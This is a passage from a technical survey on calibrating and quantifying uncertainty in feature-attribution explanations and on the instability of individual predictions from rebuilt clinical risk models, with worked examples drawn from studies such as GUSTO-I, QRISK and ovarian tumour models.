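The feature ablation results need some caution because the published table may contain a copying error. Five of the eight uncalibrated values are identical to three decimal places for zeros and for blur, including both values for ResNet50. Two different ways of altering a photograph are unlikely to produce such matches.

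### Stability from flatter probabilities

Lower sensitivity may partly be a side effect of less extreme probabilities. If a network is overconfident on altered inputs, ReCalX uses temperatures above 1, which move its probabilities closer together. Suppose a patch gets 40 points on one scan and 30 on an almost identical one. If recalibration halved every contribution, the scores would be 20 and 15, and the difference would fall from 10 points to 5, even though the two explanations would still disagree in the same proportion. With an extremely high temperature at every level, all the contributions and the sensitivity would be close to zero.

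Dividing the change by the size of the original explanation would remove the effect of a uniform reduction like this one. The published figures suggest that uniform shrinkage is not the only cause, because it would lower average and maximum sensitivity by the same percentage. For ResNet50 with Kernel SHAP, the average fell by 5% and the maximum by 25%. Uneven flattening could still explain this difference, since ReCalX uses different temperatures at different perturbation levels and can flatten some probabilities more than others. A control experiment could flatten the probabilities by a similar amount without improving calibration, and test whether sensitivity falls as far.

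Another measure avoids most of this problem. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a selection of features and test whether the model's predicted class stays the same when they reveal a few more. In one of their examples, LIME selected parts of a photograph from which a vision transformer correctly recognised a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more parts changed the prediction to a coral reef.

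An explanation has hard stability at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the predicted class. Soft stability replaces this all-or-nothing condition with the stability rate, the share of such additions that leave the class unchanged. The turtle explanation was hard stable only up to a radius of two, but its stability rate at larger radii can show whether additions that change the class are common or rare.

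Estimating the rate takes only random sampling. An error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, or about 740 for an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the image size or type of model. If 59 random additions all leave the class unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, but a few additions could still change the class.

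ReCalX doesn't change which class is most probable, so it cannot change the stability rate of a given selection of features. The rate could improve only if the recalibrated explanation selected different features, so the stability rate is a better test of ReCalX than sensitivity.

The stability rate, though, means little without the model's accuracy, because a change that raises one can lower the other. Jin and colleagues show that smoothing a model, by averaging its predictions over copies of the input with randomly hidden features, raises a guaranteed minimum for the rate. But strong smoothing makes the model less accurate, because the model responds less to every feature. If every copy hides all the features, the model gives the same answer for every input, and every explanation of it is perfectly stable. Mild smoothing gives a better compromise between stability and accuracy.

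### Calibrating only on ordinary cases

An experiment published in 2023 applied LIME to random forests and boosted trees on 25 binary classification data sets, before and after calibration with Platt scaling or Venn–Abers. Explanations of the better calibrated models were also better calibrated, as measured by ECE and log loss. The experiment led to the software package calibrated-explanations, which adds intervals to feature weights.

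A LIME explanation can have a calibration error because its linear model also produces a probability for the case being explained, which researchers can compare with the outcome. If the linear model fits the original model well near that case, the two probabilities will be close. Calibrating the original model then calibrates the explanation almost automatically.

This result is encouraging for the total but provides little evidence about how the explanation divides it among the features. In the earlier Shapley example, a fracture line contributed 22.5 points and age 7.5 to a risk of 50%. An explanation that swapped the two contributions would give the same 50% and have the same ECE and log loss, but it would lead the doctor to think that age mattered most.

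The experiment also calibrated the models on ordinary cases, which Decker and colleagues argue is not enough. Their results support this for neural networks on tabular data, where ordinary temperature scaling usually raised the worst error on altered inputs. This finding may not apply to the tree models, because trees respond differently to unusual inputs and LIME alters tabular data by drawing new values instead of replacing features with their averages. Testing whether it does would require measuring calibration on LIME's own samples.

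### Associations and causes

Even a perfectly calibrated explanation describes associations rather than causes. Mutual information measures how much a feature helps predict the outcome, whatever the reason. If radiographers tend to put a certain marker on scans of badly swollen wrists, the marker helps predict who needs a cast. A model can use the marker and be calibrated on every altered scan. A correct explanation will then give the marker a large weight, although removing the marker would not help any patient.

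*Calibrating Healthcare AI* (Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2020) found a comparable problem in a study of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. The study's network produced an interval for each class score, and training adjusted the intervals to contain the target value about 70% of the time. This differs from calibrating probabilities, but it made calibration part of the training. The network reached 74% accuracy, compared with 68% for a standard network that used the same image features.

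They then generated counterfactual images, which resembled a patient's photograph but changed the network's confidence. Some of these images showed that the network was relying on irrelevant regions in the corners as well as on the lesion, and in one case the corners led to a different diagnosis. The explanation was useful because it revealed a fault that the accuracy figures had not. If such corners happened to be more common with one disease, a model could use them and still be well calibrated, until a clinic with different cameras adopted it.

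## Explanations that state their own uncertainty

Recalibration like ReCalX's can improve an explanation, but the doctor still gets only one number per feature. If a fracture line adds 22.5 percentage points to a patient's risk, the doctor can't tell whether 15 or 30 would have been just as reasonable. Several methods therefore attach an interval or a spread to each contribution.

The 22.5 points could change for three reasons:

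- Sampling noise: LIME and Kernel SHAP query the model on a random sample of altered inputs, so a second run can give a different answer for the same patient and the same model.
- Uncertainty about the model: a network trained on other patients, or from another random seed, might rely less on the fracture line.
- Uncertainty about the calibrated probability: a calibration curve comes from a limited number of cases, and other cases would turn the same model output into a different risk.

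BayesLIME and BayesSHAP measure sampling noise. Calibrated Explanations measures uncertainty about the calibrated probability. CovLRP and UbiQTree measure uncertainty about the model by comparing the members of an ensemble. An interval that covers only one of these sources can be narrow even when the uncertainty from the others is large.

### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP in 2021. BayesLIME fits LIME's weighted linear model by Bayesian regression. It updates a prior distribution over the coefficients using the network's predictions for altered copies of the input, so each coefficient has a distribution. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also uses weighted linear regression, so the same change turns it into BayesSHAP.

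Suppose LIME makes 200 equally weighted copies of an X-ray and greys out a certain patch in half of them. The network's probabilities scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a weak prior, the standard error of the patch's coefficient is 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 1.4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either way. With 20,000 copies, it extends only 0.28 points. The 10-point scatter remains because the network is not linear around this scan. LIME can therefore estimate a coefficient very precisely even when the linear model describes the network badly.

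These intervals help developers decide how many copies to query. But developers can make them as narrow as they like with more computation, without collecting data on any new patients.

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) lists BayesLIME and BayesSHAP among the methods that give calibrated explanations. They can be calibrated only in the sense that about 95% of their intervals contain the coefficient that an unlimited number of copies would give. Neither method uses patients' outcomes, so neither can correct a miscalibrated model.

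### How Calibrated Explanations works

Löfström and colleagues' own method does use outcomes. It compares a patient's calibrated risk with the calibrated risk of altered versions of the same patient:

1. Calibrate the model with the Venn–Abers method, which gives the patient an interval and a merged probability, p.
2. Choose a feature. If it is a number, find a threshold close to the patient's value and take the calibration cases on the other side of it. Replace the patient's value with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those cases' values, one at a time. If the feature is a category, try each of the other categories.
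3. Calculate the Venn–Abers interval, from p′₀ to p′₁, and the merged probability p′ for each altered version, and average them.
4. Subtract the averages from p. The feature's weight is p − mean(p′), and its interval runs from p − mean(p′₁) to p − mean(p′₀).

In one diabetes example, a patient had a calibrated risk of about 60% and a glucose level above the threshold of 106.5. With lower glucose values, the risk averaged about 49%, so glucose got a weight of 11 percentage points. The patient's young age and small number of pregnancies each had a weight of about −7 points. The interval for blood pressure's weight included zero, so it was unclear whether blood pressure affected the prediction.

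The width of a weight's interval comes from the intervals of the altered versions. Suppose a patient has a calibrated risk of 60%, and the three altered versions have Venn–Abers intervals of 42–50%, 46–54% and 50–58%. Their merged probabilities average 50%, so the weight is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. The lower ends average 46% and the upper ends 54%, so the weight's interval runs from 6 to 14 points.

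This calculation treats the patient's own 60% as exact, although it also has a Venn–Abers interval. If that interval is 57–65%, and both probabilities may lie anywhere in their intervals, the difference between them could be from 3 to 19 percentage points. Venn–Abers intervals can also be very narrow even when a retrained model would give the patient a very different risk.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss important features. If a model predicts a high risk whenever either of two blood tests is abnormal, and both are abnormal, changing one of them has no effect, so both get a weight of zero even though together they determine the prediction. Shapley values would divide the credit between them. Changing a feature may also produce a combination of values that no calibration case has, and the Venn–Abers guarantee does not cover such combinations.

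The counterfactual version leaves out the subtraction and shows the Venn–Abers interval for each alternative value. For the diabetes patient, a glucose level below 152.5 might have lowered the risk enough to change the predicted class. Because the method tries only a few values per feature, it doesn't find the smallest change that would do this.

### Reruns and retraining

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 data sets with random forests and boosted trees. They explained 20 cases from each data set 30 times and measured how much the weight of the most influential feature varied. When the model and calibration set stayed the same across repetitions, the variance was practically zero, because the method draws no random sample.

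They then drew new training and calibration sets for each of the 30 runs and trained a new model. The explanations had an average variance of 0.015 for boosted trees and 0.012 for random forests, or standard deviations of about 12 and 11 percentage points. The models' own probabilities had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 13 points. Löfström and colleagues conclude that the explanations are fairly robust because they vary no more than the predictions do. But on the diabetes data the explanations' standard deviation was 12 to 13 points and the largest weight in the example was only 11, so retraining the model could eliminate or reverse a weight that a doctor had relied on.

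The comparison with the models' probabilities is also rough. For boosted trees, the reported variance of the probabilities is between 0.016 and 0.018 on 21 of the 25 data sets, which is surprisingly uniform for such different subjects. The experiment did not test whether the intervals around the weights were wide enough to cover the changes after retraining.

### Faster explanations and numerical outcomes

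*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) saves time by altering the calibration cases instead of the patient's data. At set-up, the software scrambles or adds noise to one feature at a time in copies of the calibration set, and fits a separate calibrator for each feature. To explain a prediction, it passes the patient's score through each of these calibrators and subtracts each result from the patient's ordinary calibrated risk. The average time per explanation fell from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds, but a few slow data sets dominate that average. The new method was about 30 times faster by the median.

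The fast version gives no counterfactuals and no thresholds, such as glucose above 106.5. More seriously, the patient's features affect the weights only through the model's score. As the algorithm is described, two patients with the same score get the same weights, even if only one of them has a fracture line.

Both versions also work for numerical outcomes, such as a laboratory value. They add the model's errors on the calibration cases to the new prediction, which gives a distribution of possible outcomes. The median of this distribution is the calibrated prediction, and two of its percentiles form the interval. A "thresholded" explanation is about the probability that the outcome falls below a chosen value.

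Löfström and colleagues compared these versions with LIME and SHAP on 31 data sets, with all outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns show their variances for the most important feature as standard deviations, in hundredths of that scale.

| Method | Seconds per explanation | Variation between reruns | Variation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| SHAP | 0.249 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
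| Calibrated Explanations | 0.023 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Fast version | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Calibrated Explanations, thresholded | 0.025 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Fast version, thresholded | 0.003 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The rerun figures are the mean variance over the data sets, and the retraining figures are the median. Calibrated Explanations didn't vary at all on reruns, but it varied more than LIME or SHAP after retraining. Its weights varied about four times as much as the predictions, which had a standard deviation of 1.3. The fast version's low figure may partly reflect smaller weights, since the comparison doesn't divide the variation by the size of the weights.

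The thresholded explanations varied even when the model stayed the same. They are very sensitive when the predicted outcome is close to the threshold. For example, if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, moving a prediction from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the probability of an outcome below 0.50 by about 8 percentage points.

### Which features make an ensemble disagree

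None of these intervals shows what other models would have made of the same patient. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain every member of an ensemble separately and compare the explanations. If each member's contributions add up to its prediction, the variance of the predictions is

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ),

where φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and the covariance is taken over the members. The terms with i = j are the variances of single features' contributions, and the others belong to pairs of features.

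The three-member ensemble that gave a patient risks of 20%, 50% and 80% might have these contributions, in percentage points:

| Member | Fracture line | Age | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The fracture line alone accounts for four ninths of the variance, and age alone accounts for one ninth. The remaining four ninths come from the two together, because the members that give the line more weight also give age more weight.

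Pairs can also reduce the variance of the predictions. If age contributed 40, 20 and 0 points instead, all three members would predict 50% and the variance would be zero, even though the contribution of the fracture line still ranged from 10 to 50 points. Getting the same prediction from every member therefore doesn't show that they attribute the patient's risk to the same features.

Bley and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. They call the combination CovLRP. To test it, they took the 100 most uncertain cases from each of seven tabular data sets with numerical outcomes. They replaced the features one by one, starting with those to which CovLRP attributed the most uncertainty, and scored how quickly the ensemble's variance fell, with lower scores for faster falls.

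| Way of ranking the features | Ensemble of ten networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, single features only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, with pairs shared out | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP did best on average, though its lead over ordinary LRP was modest. Leaving out feature pairs improved the score, even though they are part of the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that information about pairs is hard to assign to single features and becomes unreliable once several features have changed.

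In another experiment, Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female but removed every picture with a hat from the training data. On test pictures with hats, CovLRP traced much of the networks' disagreement to the hats. After further training on the missing pictures, that part of the uncertainty shrank and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%. The results for eyeglasses were similar. They had selected the 100 test pictures whose uncertainty fell most, which favours the method. Still, a hospital could use it to find out, for example, that its training data contain too few scans of patients with metal implants.

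CovLRP doesn't flag a feature that leads all the members to the same mistake, because such a feature adds nothing to the variance.

### The most important features and the least certain

*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to random forests. It draws random selections of trees from one trained forest, calculates SHAP values for each, and reports the spread of those values.

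One of Dubey and colleagues' data sets covers 4,024 women with breast cancer, and the forest predicted whether each had survived to the end of follow-up. The three features with the largest SHAP values were age, the number of lymph nodes examined and tumour size. Their SHAP values also had some of the largest spreads. Across all features, the correlation between the average size of the SHAP values and their standard deviation was 0.79, and in data on the length of stay of intensive care patients it was between 0.69 and 0.89. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the explanations are least reliable for the features that matter most.

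Much of this correlation may come from scale. If three features contribute 10, 5 and 1 points, and each contribution has a standard deviation equal to a tenth of its size, the correlation between size and standard deviation is 1, even though all three are equally reliable in relative terms. A feature that the forest never uses always contributes zero, so it counts as perfectly certain. A fairer test would divide each standard deviation by the size of its contribution.

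Sign stability, the probability that a contribution keeps the same sign, also avoids the problem of scale. In the study's breast cancer data, it was between 96% and 98% for the three most important features. The direction of their effects was therefore very consistent, and the correlation of 0.79 is a poor reason to distrust it. The intensive care results are more worrying because, for stays of three to seven days, sign stability was only 46.5% for one of the three most important features, the number of times staff had flagged the patient for discharge or transfer.

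The spread also depends on a setting, α, that controls how evenly the method draws the trees. By the standard formula for the distribution it uses, the variance between selections is at least V/(1 + α), where V is the variance between single trees. With the breast cancer study's α of 0.7, this minimum is 59% of V. A complete forest averages over its 50 trees, so the variance of its SHAP values between random seeds would be only about V/50. The reported standard deviations therefore overstate the variation between seeds at least fivefold. Dubey and colleagues describe a large α as representing high uncertainty, but by this formula it represents low uncertainty.

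All the trees are also trained on one set of patients, so the method does not directly measure how the explanation would change with another year's data. Dubey and colleagues call the variation between trees trained on the same data aleatoric. In the usual sense of the terms, it is epistemic, because it comes from how the forest was built rather than from chance in the patients' outcomes.

### Realistic and clear counterfactuals

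Uncertainty can help to choose a counterfactual explanation. A search for the smallest change that alters a prediction often produces an input that resembles no real case or lies on the border between two classes. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use low epistemic uncertainty as a sign that a counterfactual is realistic, and low aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that it is unambiguous. When their method changes a handwritten 9 into a 4, the result should look like something a person would write and should not be readable as a 9.

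Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. A realistic counterfactual x′ for the class y′ should be common among real members of that class, and

p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) · p(x′).

The classifier estimates p(y′ | x′). Other methods train a separate model to estimate p(x′), or how common inputs like x′ are. Schut and colleagues argue that the separate model is unnecessary because epistemic uncertainty tends to be low near the training data and higher further away.

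The algorithm takes an ensemble of networks, finds the feature whose change would most increase the ensemble's confidence in the target class, and changes that feature by a small step. It repeats this until the average probability of the target class exceeds a threshold. High average confidence requires both kinds of uncertainty to be low. With five networks and a threshold of 99%, each network has to give the target class at least 95%, so an input that gets a high probability from only one network will not pass. The method did better than existing ones on a common measure of whether a counterfactual resembles its new class more than its old one.

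Digits suit this approach because almost every real 4 is clearly a 4. Medical outcomes are often harder to predict from the recorded inputs. If those inputs never justify a risk above 60%, no realistic patient has a 99% risk, and a search for one will either fail or produce an input unlike any real patient. A developer would have to set a limit that real patients can reach and accept some aleatoric uncertainty.

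### Choosing an explanation by its uncertainty

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which explanation to show. If a prediction has high epistemic uncertainty, the procedure gives no explanation and reports that the model lacks relevant training data. Otherwise, it gives a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and feature attributions if aleatoric uncertainty is low.

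They tested the idea on ten tabular data sets with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the seven most similar training cases. They used the closest training case with a different label as the counterfactual for each case. They also measured how much SHAP values could change when the inputs changed slightly. The table gives the range of rank correlations with aleatoric uncertainty over the ten data sets. The SHAP column excludes the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

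| Source of the aleatoric estimate | Distance to the counterfactual | Sensitivity of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| Distances to the centre of each class | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Random forest | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.44 |

Higher aleatoric uncertainty mostly went with closer counterfactuals, which Zhu and colleagues describe as more stable. This is because cases with different labels are mixed together near a decision boundary. If four of a patient's seven nearest neighbours needed a cast and three did not, aleatoric uncertainty is high, and the closest patient with the other label is one of those seven. If all seven needed a cast, aleatoric uncertainty is low, and the closest patient who did not need one is further away than all seven.

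For the nearest-neighbour estimate, the same seven cases largely determine both quantities, so the correlation is partly built in. The random forest's estimates are a more independent test. Their correlations were mostly weak, and on two data sets they were positive.

A close counterfactual may also stop working when a hospital retrains its model. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 52% and the counterfactual's is 48%. If the new model raises both by 5 points, both are above 50% and the suggested change no longer alters the predicted class. A counterfactual with a risk of 20% would still be below 50% after the same update. Schut and colleagues' algorithm avoids borderline cases for clarity, while Zhu and colleagues' rule tends to select them because they are easy to reach.

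The results for SHAP values support the other half of the rule, since attributions were generally steadier where the classes were well separated. Excluding cases with high epistemic uncertainty strengthened the correlation on eight of the ten data sets with the nearest-neighbour estimate, but weakened it on five with the random forest. The evidence for refusing to explain uncertain predictions consists mainly of two extreme examples, a glass sample unlike any in the training data and a strange handwritten digit whose counterfactual made no sense. These examples don't show how often a refusal would spare users a misleading explanation.

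### Uncertainty as the basis of explanation

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) goes further by proposing to build counterfactual explanations on uncertainty estimates from the start. Sokol and colleagues object that most explanation methods use only the predicted class and then add a separate mechanism for each desired quality, such as realism or robustness to changes in the model. They instead express the main qualities in terms of aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and distance from the original case. They tested one version that uses only the uncertainties and another that adds distance, and both were highly competitive with existing methods on tabular data.

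Such explanations inherit every flaw of the uncertainty estimates they use. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can miss errors that all the models share, and in evidential networks they depend heavily on a setting chosen by the developer. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that methods for estimating uncertainty are still at an early stage, and that the results depend on the chosen class of models. A linear classifier, for example, becomes more certain the further a case lies from its decision boundary, even where there are no training data.

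This can lead a search for realistic counterfactuals in the wrong direction. Take three logistic regressions with one input, x, whose log-odds are 0.9x, x and 1.1x. At x = 1 they give probabilities of 71%, 73% and 75%. At x = 10, which may be far beyond any real patient, all three give more than 99.98% and differ by only about 0.01 percentage points. A search that treats low disagreement as a sign of realism would therefore rate a patient at x = 10 as far more realistic than one at x = 1. Adding distance to the search would keep the counterfactual closer to the original patient, but the realism would then come from the distance rather than the uncertainty estimate.

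## What happens to one patient's risk when a clinical model is rebuilt

A patient's predicted risk can change when developers rebuild a clinical model with different data, random seeds or modelling choices. This variation is called prediction instability, and researchers measure it by building many versions of a model and comparing each patient's predictions across them. If a rebuilt model gives a patient a different risk, it will normally give her a different explanation too, because her Shapley values add up to the gap between her predicted risk and the average prediction. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, consider it futile to explain individual predictions that are unstable.

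### Rebuilding a model from its own data

A researcher with a huge database can draw new patients for every version. A hospital usually has only the patients it has already collected, so Riley and Collins recommend the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing the old one:

1. Build the model on all n patients and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
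3. Repeat the whole model-building process on this sample, including any selection of inputs and tuning.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.

A prediction instability plot shows each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and all her bootstrap risks above it. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) summarises the scatter for patient i:

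MAPEᵢ = (1/B) · Σ_b |p̂_bi − p̂ᵢ|,

where p̂ᵢ is the original prediction, p̂_bi is the prediction from bootstrap model b, and B is the number of bootstrap models. Suppose the original model gives a patient 12% and four bootstrap models give her 6%, 9%, 15% and 22%. Her MAPE is (6 + 3 + 3 + 10)/4 = 5.5 percentage points. With a decision threshold of 10%, two of the four models would change her recommendation, so her "classification instability index" is 50%.

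Despite its name, MAPE does not measure error against the truth. Like the spread of an ensemble, it does not capture any error that all versions of the model share.

### From the average patient to a single one

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability and illustrate them with simulated data. Half of the simulated population had the event, and each person's true risk depended on one input. The researchers built 1,000 models, each on 100 people, using the lasso, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the effects of weak inputs. They also included ten irrelevant inputs, as a developer might do unknowingly.

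| Level | What should stay the same | Results with 100 people per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk | 42% to 58% in 95% of models |
| Distribution | The spread of predicted risks | Calibration curves varied widely |
| Subgroup | The average risk in a subgroup | Mostly 10% to 30% in one subgroup |
| Individual | One person's predicted risk | 14% to 85% for someone with a true risk of 50% |

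It takes 385 people to estimate an overall risk of 50% to within 5 percentage points. With that many, the calibration curves were much steadier, but the risks predicted for individuals still varied greatly. Even with 5,000 people, the prediction for someone with a true risk of 50% could be about 10 points too high or too low.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) show the same contrast with data from GUSTO-I, a trial in which 7% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days. They built one lasso model on all 40,830 patients and another on a random 500.

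| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest MAPE | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Bootstrap risks for a patient originally given 20% | 15% to 25% | About 0% to 80% |

The model built on 500 patients looked slightly better by AUROC. Its AUROC also looked stable, falling between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the bootstrap models.

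Recalibration can make individual risks less stable. With 752 GUSTO-I patients, Riley and Collins found an average MAPE of 1.9 points for the lasso and 4.4 for a random forest. Random forests are often miscalibrated, so Riley and Collins held back some of the patients for Platt scaling, and the forest's average MAPE rose to 6.7 points. There were fewer patients left to train the forest, and the calibration set was too small to estimate the Platt curve precisely.

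The bootstrap probably exaggerates the instability of forests, though. Each patient is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap samples, and a forest that partly memorises its training cases will predict differently for a patient depending on whether it trained on her. New patients are never in the training data, so testing every version on a fixed set of them avoids this problem.

### The same data with another random seed

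Retraining a model on the same data can change a patient's predicted risk. In an early demonstration, *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) trained 200 neural networks, differing only in their random seeds, on the same intensive care records to predict death in hospital. Their AUROCs averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and their ECE averaged 0.016. Yet their predicted risks for one patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. When each network's threshold was set to catch 70% of deaths, the networks' decisions matched for some patients and varied widely for others. The seed can also affect whole groups, since networks that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44.

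Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the effects of new seeds and new data. They trained each model 100 times and measured the 95% range of each patient's predictions (the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles). The table shows the average range, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

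| Model | New data, 500 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

All these models had similar overall accuracy, from 72% to 74%. Miller and Blume say the seed's effect on neural networks is comparable to that of resampling the data. By these figures, the seed's effect was 28% as large as the resampling effect with 500 cases and 54% to 60% as large with 5,000. The ratio rose because the extra data reduced the variation from resampling faster than the variation from the seed.

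They attribute seed instability mainly to flexible models, which can fit the same data equally well in many ways. But the second row of the table suggests that the training method also matters. A logistic regression with their penalty on large coefficients has one best solution, which the standard solver finds every time. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model from small random batches of cases and may stop just short of that solution. When the model was trained this way on 5,000 cases, a new seed changed the predictions nearly as much as new data did.

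Developers can easily reduce this kind of instability by averaging networks trained with different random seeds. Averaging ten networks divides the variance due to the seed by ten. However, Dusenberry and colleagues warn that a doctor who sees only the average can't tell how far the networks disagreed.

A patient's predicted risk can vary between rebuilt models without changing the decision. Miller and Blume also measured the decision flip rate, the share of pairs of models that put a patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold. In the GUSTO-I data, with a threshold of about 7%, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but most of that variation was too far above the threshold to affect treatment.

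### 59,400 models and 100 women

New samples and new seeds leave the developer's own decisions unchanged. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, varied those decisions too. They divide epistemic uncertainty about a predicted risk into three kinds:

- Estimation uncertainty comes from having a limited sample of patients.
- Model uncertainty comes from not knowing the best way to build the model.
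- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in how hospitals measure things and in which patients they treat.

The models predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from six inputs, including age, tumour size and a blood marker called CA125. The researchers combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing values, and training data from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models, and applied them all to the same 100 women from Leuven. They did this with 400, 2,000 and 10,000 training patients, using synthetic patients modelled on real ones because no hospital had enough real patients.

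The table gives the average width of a woman's 95% range in percentage points. The rows for the sample, the measurements and the hospital are for logistic regression.

| What varied | 400 patients | 2,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of patients | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Modelling choices | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Measurements and missing values | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Hospital | 15 | 12 | 11 |
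| Everything | 46 | 41 | 39 |

More data nearly eliminated the first kind of variation but had little effect on the others. A model that splits age at the median and one that fits a smooth curve will still predict different risks after training on a million patients. When everything was varied and the models were trained on 10,000 patients, one woman's predicted risks covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

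The threshold for recommending surgery was a risk of 10%. When only the sample varied, at the smallest sample size an average of 6% of the models disagreed with the majority decision for a given woman, and at the largest 1% did. When everything varied, the figures were 12% and 11%. The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout.

The models behind that stable mean differed widely. With 10,000 training patients, individual AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and at the 10% threshold some models were worse than operating on everyone. So the 39 points partly reflect differences in model quality. The study included some choices that statisticians advise against, such as splitting continuous measurements at the median. One option replaced missing CA125 values with the median for patients with the same diagnosis, which doctors don't know before surgery. AUROCs above 0.95 appeared only when data handling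 varied, so this option probably leaked the diagnosis to some models.

Even among the 27 versions of logistic regression, modelling choices produced an average range of 11 points with 10,000 patients, nearly three times the range from sampling. Barreñada and colleagues think they underestimated the full uncertainty, partly because they never changed the six inputs. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that models for deep vein thrombosis also performed similarly but varied greatly in their predictions for individual patients.

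### Heart risk in England

General practitioners in England use the QRISK2 model to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and guidelines recommend considering a statin at 10% or above. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model with the records of about 3.9 million people, then added information step by step. The table shows how the estimates changed for women whose risk was 9% to 10% under the first model.

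| Model | Middle 95% of these women's risks |
|---|---|
| Inputs of QRISK2 | 9% to 10% by selection |
| Inputs of its successor, QRISK3 | 8.0% to 13.5% |
| Plus other known risk factors, such as anxiety | 7.7% to 16.1% |
| Plus calendar year | 4.9% to 15.0% |
| Plus region | 4.6% to 15.5% |
| Same model, more realistic values for missing measurements | 4.4% to 16.3% |

The average confidence interval for the first model's predictions was 9.1% to 9.9%. It was narrow because it covered only estimation uncertainty, which was small with so many patients. Harrell's C, a version of the AUROC for data on when events happen, was 0.86 for the first model and 0.87 for the last.

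Calendar year mattered most because the rate of cardiovascular disease was falling by about 4% a year. Pate and colleagues estimated that the final model would move 3.8 million people in England below the statin threshold, 57% of those previously above it. Much of that shift corrects out-of-date risks, so it does not mean that these people's risks are impossible to determine.

Smaller samples also make a patient's predicted risk less stable. In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) repeatedly sampled patients from the same database. They found substantial instability in risk scores with samples of 10,000 patients, about as many as some established cardiovascular models used. The instability remained even among models with good discrimination or calibration.

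### One woman, several correct risks

Adding an input to a model can change a patient's predicted risk without either the old or the new model being wrong. Suppose 1,000 women have an ovarian tumour, and doctors can check for solid tissue on a scan and for a raised blood marker.

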